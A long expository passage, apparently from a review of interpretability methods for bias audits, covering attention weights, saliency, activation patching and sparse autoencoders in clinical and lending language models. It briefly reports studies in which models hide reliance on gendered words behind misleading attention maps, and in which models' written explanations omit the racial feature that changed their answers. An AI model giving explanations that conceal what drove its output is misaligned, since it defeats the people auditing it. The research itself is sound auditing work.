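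This result is weaker than it looks because texts contain redundant information. A question about sport may have several sentences that each identify the topic on their own. Occlusion has the same problem. In the earlier example, severe pain alone was enough for the model to recommend the opioid, so removing the descriptor changed nothing.

Comparing rankings gives stronger evidence against attention as an explanation. Serrano and Smith ranked items by attention weight and, separately, by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. For each ranking, they removed items from the top down until the decision changed. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking changed the decision with fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. In models without that mixing, attention did about as well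 as gradients or better.

### The reply from attention's defenders

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the weak correlations convincing but objected to the replacement weights. A model's attention weights come from a component trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace disconnected that component and searched for new weights separately for each text. An average film review in their data has 179 tokens, and the model reduces the 179 weights to one number, so many sets of weights give the same result, as expected. Finding such sets doesn't show that any trained model would produce them.

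Some of the tasks also didn't need learned attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter set all the weights equal and measured the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The score for telling business news from world news fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so shuffling the weights on that task proves very little. The score on the diabetes task fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

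They then trained complete models to copy the original model's predictions while attending to different words. The diabetes copy had the same F1 score as the original, and its predicted probabilities differed by an average of 0.015. Its attention differed from the original's by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 0.69. Trainable models can therefore have alternative attention weights, although these are less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace found.

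The original weights still had an advantage on the diabetes task. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave different sets of weights to a simple model that processes each word separately. Its F1 score was 0.404 with equal weights, 0.503 with the copy's weights and 0.753 with the original model's, so the original attention had evidently learned something about which words matter. On the anaemia task, the scores were nearly the same, at 0.932 with the copy's weights and 0.931 with the original's.

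The rest of the disagreement is about the word "explanation". Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which gives people a sensible reason for the output, from a faithful one. They regard attention as one of several possible explanations, and they think having alternatives is not a problem if an explanation only needs to be plausible. But they also write that their results should make researchers hesitate to treat attention as the only faithful explanation of a decision.

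A bias audit needs faithful explanations, because one that is only plausible can hide the bias. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) found that models can rely on gendered words while giving them little attention, and that the resulting attention maps misled human readers. Slack and colleagues (2020) similarly found that LIME and SHAP can give misleading explanations of biased models.

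Both sides of this exchange accept that attention correlates weakly with other importance measures, so that is the stronger half of the case. The argument from alternative weights depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that searching for alternative weights worked for classification but not for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. A yes-or-no question about an opioid has only two outcomes, so it is closer to the classification tasks.

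### A position is not a word

Transformers, the design behind current language models, make the problem worse because they mix information across words in every layer. By the upper layers, the position of "fracture" may hold information about the patient's race, as with "moaning" in the earlier rollout example. If the last token then gives "fracture" a weight of 0.85 and "Black" a weight of 0.01, the patient's race can still affect the answer, even though a heatmap would show most of the attention on the injury.

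The position of one descriptor can also contain information about another. These models pass information only forwards, so in "Black woman" the position of "woman" can contain information about "Black", but not the reverse. An auditor therefore cannot assume that attention to "woman" is about gender.

*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) found that, in all of its models, attention agreed better with the importance of the mixed representations at each position than with the importance of the input words.

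A study of hate speech shows the effect in a biased transformer. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection*, trained BERT to recognise misogynous tweets. The model wrongly classified "You are a smart woman" as misogynous. Deleting "woman" lowered the probability of that label by 0.48, so the word was clearly responsible, and Attanasio and colleagues could check which methods found it:

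| Method | "smart" | "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | −0.03 | 0.78 |
| Sampling and occlusion | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Gradient | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.35 | −0.20 |

SHAP and the occlusion method identified "woman". Both work by removing or replacing words, as the check did, which gave them an advantage. The plain gradient hardly distinguished the two words, and integrated gradients gave "woman" a negative score.

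The attention maps did not help. In layer 3, one head gave high weights to "a" and another did not. In layer 10, the weights formed a block around "smart" and "woman". Attanasio and colleagues also measured how much each input word contributed to the representation at each position. In the lower layers, each position mostly contained its own word. In the upper layers, every word in the sentence contributed strongly to the positions of "smart" and "woman", so a weight on either position was partly a weight on the other words.

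This part of the study examined only a few sentences by eye. In Wang and colleagues' larger test, attention weights helped find BERT's biased predictions, at least before training to reduce bias. The findings are compatible because a weight can help sort thousands of comments by how much they depend on a group word, even if nobody could find that word on the map of a single head.

### Large weights on small vectors

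Because the layer multiplies each weight by a value vector, a large weight on a short vector may contribute very little. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Token | Attention weight | Length of vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| "Black" | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |

The comma has three times the weight of "Black", but "Black" contributes almost seven times as much.

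*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) proposed measuring a token's contribution by the length of αⱼ f(xⱼ) instead of by the attention weight alone. Here αⱼ is the attention weight on token j, and f(xⱼ) is the token's value vector multiplied by the head's final matrix.

Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT gives very large weights to full stops, commas and the special tokens that mark where a passage begins and ends. Kobayashi and colleagues applied this method to BERT with 992 Wikipedia passages and found that these tokens contribute little, because their vectors are short where their weights are large. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the token that separates passages, but only −0.06 for ordinary words.

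The twentyfold difference in length in the example would be unusual for two ordinary words. On average, the standard deviation of the lengths within a head was 22% of the mean. But the more common a word was in BERT's training data, the shorter its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of 0.75), while the attention weights showed almost no such pattern. Two descriptors with equal attention weights may therefore contribute unequally if one is much more common. An auditor with access to the model's weights can calculate the products with little extra work, and should prefer them.

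Length doesn't settle the matter either, because a vector also has a direction. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, write the effect of an edit on the log-odds as

change in log-odds = ‖Δz‖ × ‖v‖ × cos(Δz, v)

Here Δz is the change in the model's final representation, and v is the direction that separates "yes" from "no". If Δz is at right angles to v, the cosine is zero and the answer stays the same, however large Δz is. If the cosine is negative, the change makes the opioid less likely. Attention weights don't measure the angle between Δz and v.

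### The first token

Language models give a lot of attention to the first token of a text, almost regardless of what that token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, found one by accident while measuring how attention falls with distance in several small open models. Attention declined steadily except at exactly 100 tokens, where their sampling landed on the start of the text. In Llama 3.2 1B, the average weight there was about 3.7 times the weight on a token only five places back.

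The causal mask, which stops tokens from attending to later ones, helps create the attention sink. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that every later position can attend to the first token, while the first token receives no information from other tokens. This makes it a stable place for a head to put spare attention. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens, so this attention adds little to the head's output.

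Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that the sink is useful to the model. If every head had to spread its weight over meaningful words, repeated averaging would make the representations at different positions too similar. Attending to the first token instead lets a head add almost nothing to those representations.

Sinks can distort a comparison between two patients' prompts because attention weights must sum to one. Suppose the first token gets 0.80 of the attention in the Black woman's prompt and 0.84 in the white woman's, and the race word gets a tenth of the rest in each. "Black" then has a weight of 0.020 and "white" has 0.016. The weight on "Black" is 25% higher, even though both words get the same share of the attention outside the sink.

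An auditor can correct for the attention sink by leaving out the first token and rescaling the rest. This may discard useful information, since *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work on models that process images and text in which the sink held general information that affected the output. The first token is also worth checking. Many models insert a special marker there, but if a model does not, a prompt that begins "Black woman, 45" puts the descriptor in the sink.

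### Tests on newer language models

Several recent studies have repeated the comparison between attention and other scores on open models, most of which are fairly small. None of these studies covers the strongest commercial systems, because attention analysis requires access to a model's weights.

*Noiser* (2025) compares ten methods on six models. On one task, last-layer attention had an average faithfulness score of 0.47 and attention rollout had 0.48, compared with 2.40 for input times gradient and 3.01 for occlusion. These averages may be unreliable, because eight of the ten methods have identical scores for two different Gemma models, which looks like a copying error. However, attention also scored lower than occlusion on Llama 3 8B, with 1.08 against 4.22.

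Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, got a more mixed result on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They masked words at random, with probabilities that depended on each method's scores, while keeping the expected number of retained words the same for every method. When they kept mostly high-scoring words, last-layer attention preserved the output nearly as well as input times gradient did, averaging 0.493 versus 0.504 for one model and 0.461 versus 0.467 for the other. Random scores gave 0.427 and 0.365.

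In the test that removed the high-scoring words instead, attention did no better than random scores. It averaged 0.768 and 0.507 for the two models, against 0.779 and 0.499 for random scores. Input times gradient was clearly better than random for the first model (0.878) but not for the second (0.493). Attention may therefore find enough words to support an answer while missing others that also matter, which is a serious problem if a missed word states the patient's race.

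Chlenski and colleagues asked models yes-or-no questions about short passages, the same form as the opioid question, then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the change in log-odds. Attention patterns were very similar across five open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with a median r² of 0.90. Here r² is the share of variation in one measure that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for. But one model's attention accounted for almost none of the variation in another model's deletion effects, with a median r² of 0.005 and a maximum of 0.042.

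That figure makes attention look worse than it is. A deletion can raise or lower the log-odds, while an attention weight is never negative, so attention would do badly on this test even if it perfectly predicted the size of each effect. The test also compares different models, although deletion effects in one model did predict those in another fairly well (a median r² of 0.40). The result is most useful as a warning to auditors of commercial systems, because attention in an open model explained almost none of the variation in deletion effects in GPT and Gemini models (a median r² of 0.001).

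Experiments that change attention directly give evidence for both sides. Dangal and Shakya pushed four small models to attend more to articles, prepositions and punctuation. Attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24% where they measured it, but the models' predictions did not improve overall. Zhang and colleagues put three contradictory passwords into a long text and gradually increased attention to the second one. Its probability rose from about 14% to about 40%, and it replaced the first password as the model's answer. Attention to a position matters when the position contains something relevant to the answer, but the attention weight alone doesn't show whether it does.

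Defenders can also reply that most of these tests used crude forms of attention. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) scored methods on how well they found the relevant words in a question-answering task. Rollout scored 0.147, barely above the 0.113 for random scores, but a better way of combining attention across layers scored 0.601 and matched a more complex method. Learned combinations such as AT2 also help, to a limited extent. In Zhang and colleagues' hidden-password test on Llama 2 7B, AT2 put 21% of its total score on relevant words in a 1,000-token prompt, compared with 7.5% if the score were spread evenly. In a 4,000-token prompt it put 7% on them, compared with 1.9%.

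### What "the model attends to 'Black'" means

In the earlier example, attention from the last token of the fracture prompt in layer 24 averaged 0.030 to "Black" and 0.020 to "white". If the same difference appears across many cases and harmless rewording doesn't produce it, the model processes the two groups' notes differently. The weight also shows a direct route by which information about race could reach the answer, so that layer is a sensible place to investigate.

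None of this establishes that race affected the prescription. In everyday English, attending to something means considering it, but here the word refers to a share in a weighted average. For example, *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compared cases where a model obeyed an instruction not to use a particular word with cases where it used the word anyway. Among the prompts that produced most of the failures, the average attention to the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. Anyone who saw only the weights could not have told whether the model would follow the instruction.

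A low weight on "Black" doesn't show that race had no effect on the answer either, since information about race may have reached the answer through "woman" or "moaning". An auditor can report as a measurement that the answer position gave "Black" a weight of 0.030, but needs evidence that the refusal depends on the patient's race to claim that the model refused the opioid because the patient was Black.

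## The case for changing the input or the model's internals instead

Some researchers prefer interventions to both saliency and attention because the surest way to identify a cause is to change it and watch the output. In their view, a heatmap of the fracture prompt can at most suggest what to change. If "Black" has a large saliency score but replacing the word leaves the log-odds of the opioid at 0.847, the score was misleading. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, contrast SHAP, which approximates a model's behaviour from the outside, with experiments that change the model's internal values and measure the effect.

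Occlusion and SHAP also edit the prompt, so their contrast with interventions is less sharp than it sounds. But they delete words or combine many edits into one score, whereas an intervention measures the difference between two specific cases.

### Swapping the descriptor

The simplest intervention is to swap the descriptor, as in the counterfactual pairs for the fracture case. Unlike a saliency score, the result doesn't depend on a choice of baseline or a way of combining numbers.

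Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, tested ClinicalBERT by swapping demographic descriptors in its input. ClinicalBERT is a version of BERT trained further on notes from MIMIC-III, a database of patient records from a Boston hospital. It predicts a hidden word from the words on either side rather than writing answers. Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, inserted descriptors for eight combinations of race and gender, and hid one word in each sentence. In one sentence, the hidden word describes how a patient reacted when staff tried to reposition them. Soetan then compared the probabilities of words such as "agitated" and "requested" with their probabilities for a white man.

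"Agitated" was less probable for Black men and women than for white men, and more probable for Hispanic and Asian men. "Requested", "agreed" and "declined" were all less probable for Black men and women, so the model wasn't simply describing them as uncooperative.

Soetan also checked whether these differences matched the direction of word-frequency differences in the notes. "Refused" appeared 15.38 times per 10,000 words in Black patients' notes and 7.75 times in white patients' notes, yet ClinicalBERT gave it a lower probability for Black women than for white men. Of 32 significant findings, 21 (65.6%) contradicted the notes in this way. Soetan concludes that the model mostly generated the bias rather than inheriting it from the training data.

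The swaps are reasonable evidence that the descriptors changed ClinicalBERT's predictions, although the reported statistics imply that the test of "agitated" used only about nine sentences. The conclusion about where the bias came from is much weaker. Soetan sorted the notes by the race in the hospital's admission records, but a language model learns only from the text. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace found that only 4.3% of their sample of MIMIC-III notes mentioned race. "Black" would therefore seldom have appeared near "refused" in the notes used to train ClinicalBERT, however often "refused" appeared in Black patients' notes. BERT had also been trained on books and Wikipedia before any hospital notes, so some associations could have come from there.

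The count of 21 out of 32 is also weak evidence, because 32 coin tosses give at least 21 heads about 5.5% of the time, and these findings are less independent than coin tosses. Soetan's tables list only 17 of the 32. Some comparisons with the notes depend on very few words. The rates for Black patients are all multiples of about 0.77, which implies that "agitated" appeared six times in their notes. One fewer appearance would have reversed the comparison with white patients. The contradiction rate was higher for Black patients, at 12 out of 15, but has the same weaknesses.

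A swap also tests only the prompts that the auditor thought to try. In a mortgage study, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 12B model 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's name. Gemma approved 27.3% of applicants with white-associated names and 27.1% of those with Black-associated names. They then had another model search for instructions that would create a gap. One set told Gemma to favour an established professional background and didn't mention names or race. With those instructions, the approval rates were 15.6% for white-associated names and 7.8% for Black-associated names. A hospital that changes its prompt after an audit should therefore run the swaps again.

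### Activation patching on the fracture case

A swap shows that "Black" changed the answer, but it doesn't show what happened inside the model between the word and the answer. Activation patching investigates this by swapping an internal value, or activation, instead of a word. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure, which according to *PatchLens* (2026) takes two prompts and three runs of the model:

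1. Run the white woman's prompt and save the model's internal values. The log-odds are 1.386.
2. Run the Black woman's prompt. The log-odds are 0.847.
3. Run the Black woman's prompt again, but at one layer and one word position, overwrite the model's numbers with those saved from the white woman's run. The later layers then continue from the altered numbers.
4. Calculate how much of the demographic difference moved with the copied numbers:

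share moved = [f(patched) − f(Black)] / [f(white) − f(Black)]

Repeating steps 3 and 4 for other layers and positions produces a map of the model. The two prompts need the same number of tokens so that their positions match. These are invented results for a model with 32 layers:

| Numbers copied from the white woman's run | Log-odds | Share moved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.847 | 0% |
| Position of "Black", before layer 1 | 1.386 | 100% |
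| Position of "Black", after layer 16 | 1.063 | 40% |
| Position of "moaning", after layer 16 | 1.009 | 30% |
| Last position, after layer 32 | 1.386 | 100% |

Copying the numbers before layer 1 is the same as swapping the word, so it moves the whole difference. Copying the last position after the final layer also moves all of it, because the model computes its answer from those numbers. The informative results come from the layers in between. After layer 16, part of the influence of "Black" is at the position of "moaning", which suggests that race changed how the model processed the patient's moans. An attention weight might suggest this route, but patching measures how much the answer depends on it, and in which direction. The shares don't have to add up to 100%, because the effects of two positions can overlap or depend on each other.

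An auditor who copies values between runs in only one direction can miss a component that matters. Suppose the log-odds fall only if two components, A and B, both carry the signal that the patient is Black. Copying A's value from the white woman's run into the Black woman's run removes the fall, but copying A's value the other way does nothing, because B still lacks the signal. If either component alone is enough to lower the log-odds, only copying from the Black woman's run into the white woman's run has an effect. Heimersheim and Nanda describe copying in one direction as a test of whether a component is necessary for a behaviour, and copying in the other as a test of whether it is sufficient.

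Researchers can also miss a component because other components may compensate when its value changes. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

The map depends on which prompts are paired. Pairing a prompt about a Black woman with one about a white woman maps the effect of race, while pairing it with one about a white man mixes race and gender. Patching is more precise here than ablation, which sets a value to zero and so removes all its information, including any about the fracture.

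### Patching gender and race into clinical prompts

Ahsan and colleagues used a variant of this procedure on OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model. They asked it to write short descriptions of patients with particular diseases. The patient was a woman in 98% of the sarcoidosis descriptions and 94% of the multiple sclerosis descriptions, compared with about 64% and 76% of real patients in the United States.

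To find where the model represented gender, researchers ran the sentence "The patient is Male" and saved the MLP output for "Male" at each layer. They then copied these outputs into a prompt about a disease, one layer and token at a time, and measured how much the probability of "Male" rose. This patch had the strongest effect at layer 18, on the last token of the disease's name. At normal strength, it didn't change the patient's gender in the model's descriptions, but at double strength or more, it made every patient male. The patch hardly changed the text's fluency, as measured by another model.

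A patch from the phrase "prostate cancer", which only implies that the patient is male, worked the same way. At five times its normal strength, it also changed the pronouns in 25 of 26 sentences about professions such as nursing. For colon cancer, which the model usually assigned to men, a normal-strength patch from "preeclampsia", a complication of pregnancy, raised the share of women from 8% to 96%.

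Race was harder to locate. Patches at layer 4 and at layers 18 to 20 changed the patient's race, but less reliably than the gender patch changed gender. Patching several neighbouring layers together worked better, which suggests that information about race is more spread out.

Ahsan and colleagues then tested whether these patches affected a clinical prediction. They took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, replaced the gendered words with neutral ones and asked whether each patient was at risk of depression. They patched in a gender or race at double strength, and also tried stating it in the prompt:

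| Comparison | Difference with patching | Difference with stated group |
|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | 3.5 points | 3.6 points |
| Black minus white patients | 8.25 points | 4.3 points |

For gender, the two methods agree closely, which suggests that the patch acted much as the word would have. For race, the patch had about twice the effect of the word. Ahsan and colleagues used patching partly because a model may have biases that explicit wording doesn't reveal. The larger effect could reflect such a bias, or it could result from doubling the patch's strength. The patching results also varied across four wordings of the question, with a spread of 5.8 points for race. A hospital that wants to know how its model treats patients whose notes state their race should rely on the 4.3.

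### Sparse autoencoders and a feature for Black patients

Patching a whole layer moves everything stored at that position, which may include far more than race. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate this information. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites the numbers at one position as a combination of features, choosing only a few from a list of thousands. *SteerRM* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimises:

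L = ‖h − Dec(f)‖² + λ‖f‖₁

Here h is the model's list of numbers, f is the list of feature strengths, and Dec turns the features back into an approximation of h. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second, weighted by λ, penalises using many features. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the words that activate it. Labels based on general text can be wrong for medical text. For example, Ahsan and Wallace found that a feature labelled "vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to heart valve replacements in hospital notes.

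They studied two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with two and nine billion parameters, and looked for features that predicted whether a note's patient was Black or white. In both models, the most predictive feature responded to phrases such as "African American". When a Black patient's note was compared with a white patient's, this feature was stronger in the Black patient's note 63% of the time in the smaller model and 72% in the larger one, where chance would be 50%. It also responded to mentions of cocaine, incarceration and gunshot wounds.

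Ahsan and Wallace then raised the feature's strength while the models read 500 hospital summaries and judged whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points for the smaller model and 80 for the larger one. Raising a feature for white patients changed that share by −1 and +9 points, respectively.

The models also had to state the patient's race and explain their answers. With the feature raised, the smaller model always described the patient as Black and the larger one did so 78% of the time, but neither model gave race as a reason in any explanation. In one, the model wrote that the patient had high stress and anxiety and took medication for a mental health condition. An auditor who read only the explanations would have missed the feature's effect.

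It is less clear that race produced this effect. The feature responded to gunshot wounds and incarceration as well as to race, so raising it may have made the model treat the patient as violent as well as Black. Ahsan and Wallace also chose how far to raise it partly by how many "yes" answers resulted, so 51 and 80 points are closer to the largest effect they could produce than to a typical one. Because they changed an internal value and not the note, the model had no statement of race to cite. The experiment shows that written reasoning can omit something that changed the answer. Swapping the race in the summaries would show how often this happens in ordinary use.

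Setting the feature to zero reduced bias in a simple task. When the smaller model described patients who abused cocaine, 88% of the patients were Black. The share fell to 64% when the prompt told the model to avoid stereotypes, and to 46% when the feature was set to zero. Descriptions of patients with two other conditions showed the same pattern.

In more realistic tasks, the features were much less useful. When Ahsan and Wallace swapped the patient's race in hospital notes and Q-Pain vignettes, the log-odds changed significantly in all five combinations of task and model. On Q-Pain, the smaller model favoured Black patients by 0.17 and the larger one favoured white patients by 0.20. A log-odds gap of 0.20 would lower the probability of pain relief from 0.80 to about 0.77. Setting all the race-related features to zero left three of the five gaps unchanged and reduced the others by only 0.05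 and 0.03. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced four of the gaps but overcorrected the fifth.

The simple swap detected differences that the features could barely influence. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be more entangled with clinical concepts in realistic tasks. Tripathy and Buckmann also failed to find race-related features with sparse autoencoders in their mortgage study, although other changes to the model's internal values had strong effects.

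### Are the altered states realistic?

The most serious objection to internal interventions is that they can put a model into a state that no real prompt would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural states are pairs of numbers that lie within a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural, but copying the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. They also measured such departures in three common intervention techniques, including sparse autoencoders.

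Changing a model's internal activations can push them outside their normal range. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect the later layers, but if it activates a pathway that the model never normally uses, the intervention can produce the expected answer for the wrong reason.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested how often this happens in four models with up to seven billion parameters. Liu and Chen measured how much the answer depended on unusual activity in later layers. On grammar and pronoun tasks, none of the successful patches of a whole position relied heavily on such activity, and with other standard methods at most 0.8% did. Some of these patches were applied at up to five times their normal strength, which is reassuring about Ahsan and colleagues' doubled patches.

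But the check misses nearly all cases where every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual. When Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in the models, it caught at most 2.6% of these cases, compared with 80% to 94% of those where individual neurons left their normal range.

Results from more extreme interventions are less trustworthy. Tripathy and Buckmann took the average difference in the model's internals between applications with Black-associated and white-associated names and multiplied it by up to 40. Adding the result to the middle layers turned almost all of 32 approvals for applicants with white-associated names into denials. Adding differences between names associated with the same race had much less effect, so the denials weren't just a result of damaging the model. But a model that rejects applicants only when the difference is multiplied by 40 may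 never do so in practice.

Swapped prompts can also be unrealistic. Anderson and colleagues suggest that changing only the race in a patient's record can make the record implausible, since other entries may be related to race.

### How far the results extend

The clinical experiments with internal interventions cover OLMo and two Gemma models, all with nine billion parameters or fewer. Stronger models may represent race and gender differently, and findings about even a single model may not stay valid for long. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (Chandna, Bashir and Sen, 2025) looked for the connections behind national stereotypes in GPT-2 and Llama 2. The most important connections for "Afghan people are so" barely overlapped with those for the same sentence beginning "As expected". They also changed after further training on Shakespeare, which is unrelated to nationality.

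Removing such connections can damage other abilities. In the smallest GPT-2 model, disrupting the top 400 connections reduced the measured bias by 36% but worsened performance on a grammatical judgement test by 23%. The losses in Llama 2 were smaller.

Knowing where in the model an effect occurs also doesn't identify which input word is responsible. If a patch at layer 18 changes the prescription, the information there could have come from "Black", the patient's name or a remark about an interpreter. Using two prompts that differ in one word settles this, but the auditor could have learned the same thing by swapping the word. Features are more helpful, because an auditor can see which words activate them, as with "cocaine" in the Gemma models. *Tracing the Latent Threads* examines neurons that respond to direct and indirect cues to race.

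### Cost and access compared with saliency

Swapping the descriptor is the only intervention here that works on a commercial model whose weights are secret. Occlusion and SHAP have the same advantage but need more runs. For a counterfactual pair of 60-token notes and a model with 32 layers, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Needs weights? | Model runs for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptor swap | No | 2 |
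| Occlusion of every token | No | 122 |
| Input times gradient | Yes | 2 forward, 2 backward |
| Activation patching, every layer and position | Yes | 1,922 |
| Attribution patching | Yes | 2 forward, 1 backward |

Even if the auditor has to estimate probabilities from 400 answers per prompt, the swap takes only 800 answers. Patching only the descriptor and the last position reduces the number of runs from 1,922 to 66. Sparse autoencoders also require someone to train one for each layer under study, though Ahsan and Wallace were able to use a published set for Gemma 2. A university laboratory could obtain the necessary hardware. Ahsan and colleagues used two A100 graphics processors, and Ahsan and Wallace used two newer H200s.

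Attribution patching, the last method in the table, uses gradients to estimate the result of every patch at once. It is closely related to gradient saliency, with the other patient's prompt as the baseline. Chandna and colleagues used it to rank the connections in their models, then disrupted the highest-ranked ones and measured how much the bias changed.

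## Does a high score on a descriptor mean the answer depends on the patient's group?

A high saliency score on "woman" shows that the model's output is sensitive to that word in the way the method measures, but an auditor usually wants to know whether the answer would have been different for a man. The score and the demographic difference can fail to match even in functions small enough to check by hand.

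### Two toy functions

Let one number, e, stand for the patient descriptor. It is −1 for "man", 1 for "woman" and 0 if the prompt has no descriptor. A real embedding contains thousands of numbers, but one is enough to show the problem.

The first function is f(e) = e². Its output is 1 for a man or a woman and 0 when the prompt omits the patient's gender. A model might behave like this if it were more likely to recommend treatment for patients whose notes look complete. Removing "man" or "woman" changes the output by 1, so both words get a high occlusion score, even though replacing one with the other doesn't change the output.

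The second function is g(e) = tanh(10e), which rises steeply from about −1 to about 1 near e = 0 and is almost flat everywhere else. Its slope at either word is about 8 × 10⁻⁸, so gender would get a score near zero with a gradient method. But replacing one word with the other changes the output by about 2, nearly the function's full range.

| Measure for "woman" | f(e) = e² | g(e) = tanh(10e) |
|---|---|---|
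| Gradient | 2 | 0.00000008 |
| Input times gradient | 2 | 0.00000008 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1 | 1 |
| Size of the change when "man" replaces "woman" | 0 | 2 |

The gradient gives "woman" a higher score in the function without a demographic difference than in the function with one. Occlusion and integrated gradients give "woman" the same score in both, so neither method distinguishes the two functions.

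With occlusion and integrated gradients, an auditor can tell whether the output depends on the patient's group by scoring both words and subtracting one signed score from the other. In f, both words score 1, so the difference is 0. In g, "man" scores −1, so the difference is 1 − (−1) = 2. An auditor who dropped the signs would get 0 for both functions and miss that g depends on the group. But scoring "man" requires running the second prompt, and comparing the two outputs would answer the question without any scores.

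In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace several known failures of these methods to the assumptions behind them, including the choice of reference input. They conclude that a score is meaningful only relative to those assumptions and propose a checklist for reporting them.

Scoring methods disagree in similar ways on real models. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) scored the words of one sentence for a BERT sentiment classifier. The word "eastwood" scored highest with the L2 gradient, lowest with input times gradient and LIME, and in the middle with integrated gradients. A developer who suspected that the model relied on certain names could have found evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

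### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that this is a general problem for methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sum of its scores for each model.

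The theorem also requires a class of models that can represent functions made of straight segments joined at corners. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

Suppose an auditor uses the scores to decide between two claims about how the model responds to a changed input, such as "the output rises" and "the output stays the same". Under these conditions, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the decision will beat a random guess. A guess that picks "rises" 70% of the time is right for 70% of the models where the output rises and 30% of those where it stays the same, for a total of 100%. In the worst case, no rule based on the scores can beat that total.

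When a descriptor can be "woman", "man" or absent and the baseline is zero, the score for "woman" depends only on the model's outputs for a woman and for no descriptor. If these outputs are 1 and 0, the score is 1. The output for a man could still be 1, −1 or −5, which would make the demographic difference 0, 2 or 6. A flexible class of models contains all three cases, and the score is the same in each.

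An auditor can draw only limited conclusions from the theorem. It assumes inputs that vary continuously or take more than a few values, so it doesn't directly cover a swap between two words, although the three-value example leads to the same conclusion. The proof also doesn't cover gradients or LIME, which Bilodeau and colleagues tested only in experiments. Finally, the theorem is a worst-case result, showing that misleading models exist without estimating how often training produces one.

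Other theorems apply to inputs that carry the same information, as "woman" and "she" do in a medical note. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In its simulation, the order of two inputs with equal effects flipped about half the time. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds that when inputs are correlated, scoring them individually can fail even for very simple functions, but scoring them in groups can work. An auditor who wants to measure the effect of gender should therefore score all the gendered words in a note as one unit.

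### Why a test on a defined task can still succeed

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest defining exactly what the user wants to know, then querying the model directly. In the fracture case, the user wants to know whether the log-odds of an opioid change with the patient's group, so the direct query is to swap the group and compare the log-odds.

The theorem does not rule out saliency methods that work on particular models and tasks, but someone has to check that they do. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls these checks task-specific evaluation. One of its examples is finding the input changes that flip a model's output, which is close to what a bias audit needs. The hate-speech test in which reliance scores rose with individual unfairness was one such check.

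It is difficult to know in advance which words a model relies on, so Bastings and colleagues created data in which they chose those words themselves. They took collections of film reviews and online comments and added examples containing a made-up token that determined the label, whatever the rest of the text said. In harder versions, the label depended on two tokens together or on their order. They trained one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.

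On test texts that all contained the planted tokens, the first kind of model was right at least 99.7% of the time, while the second was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. The first must therefore have been using the planted tokens, so a faithful method should rank them highest. Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even with simple rules, while one method that others had judged too simplistic worked very well for BERT. Details such as the baseline and whether the method explained logits or probabilities could change the results substantially.

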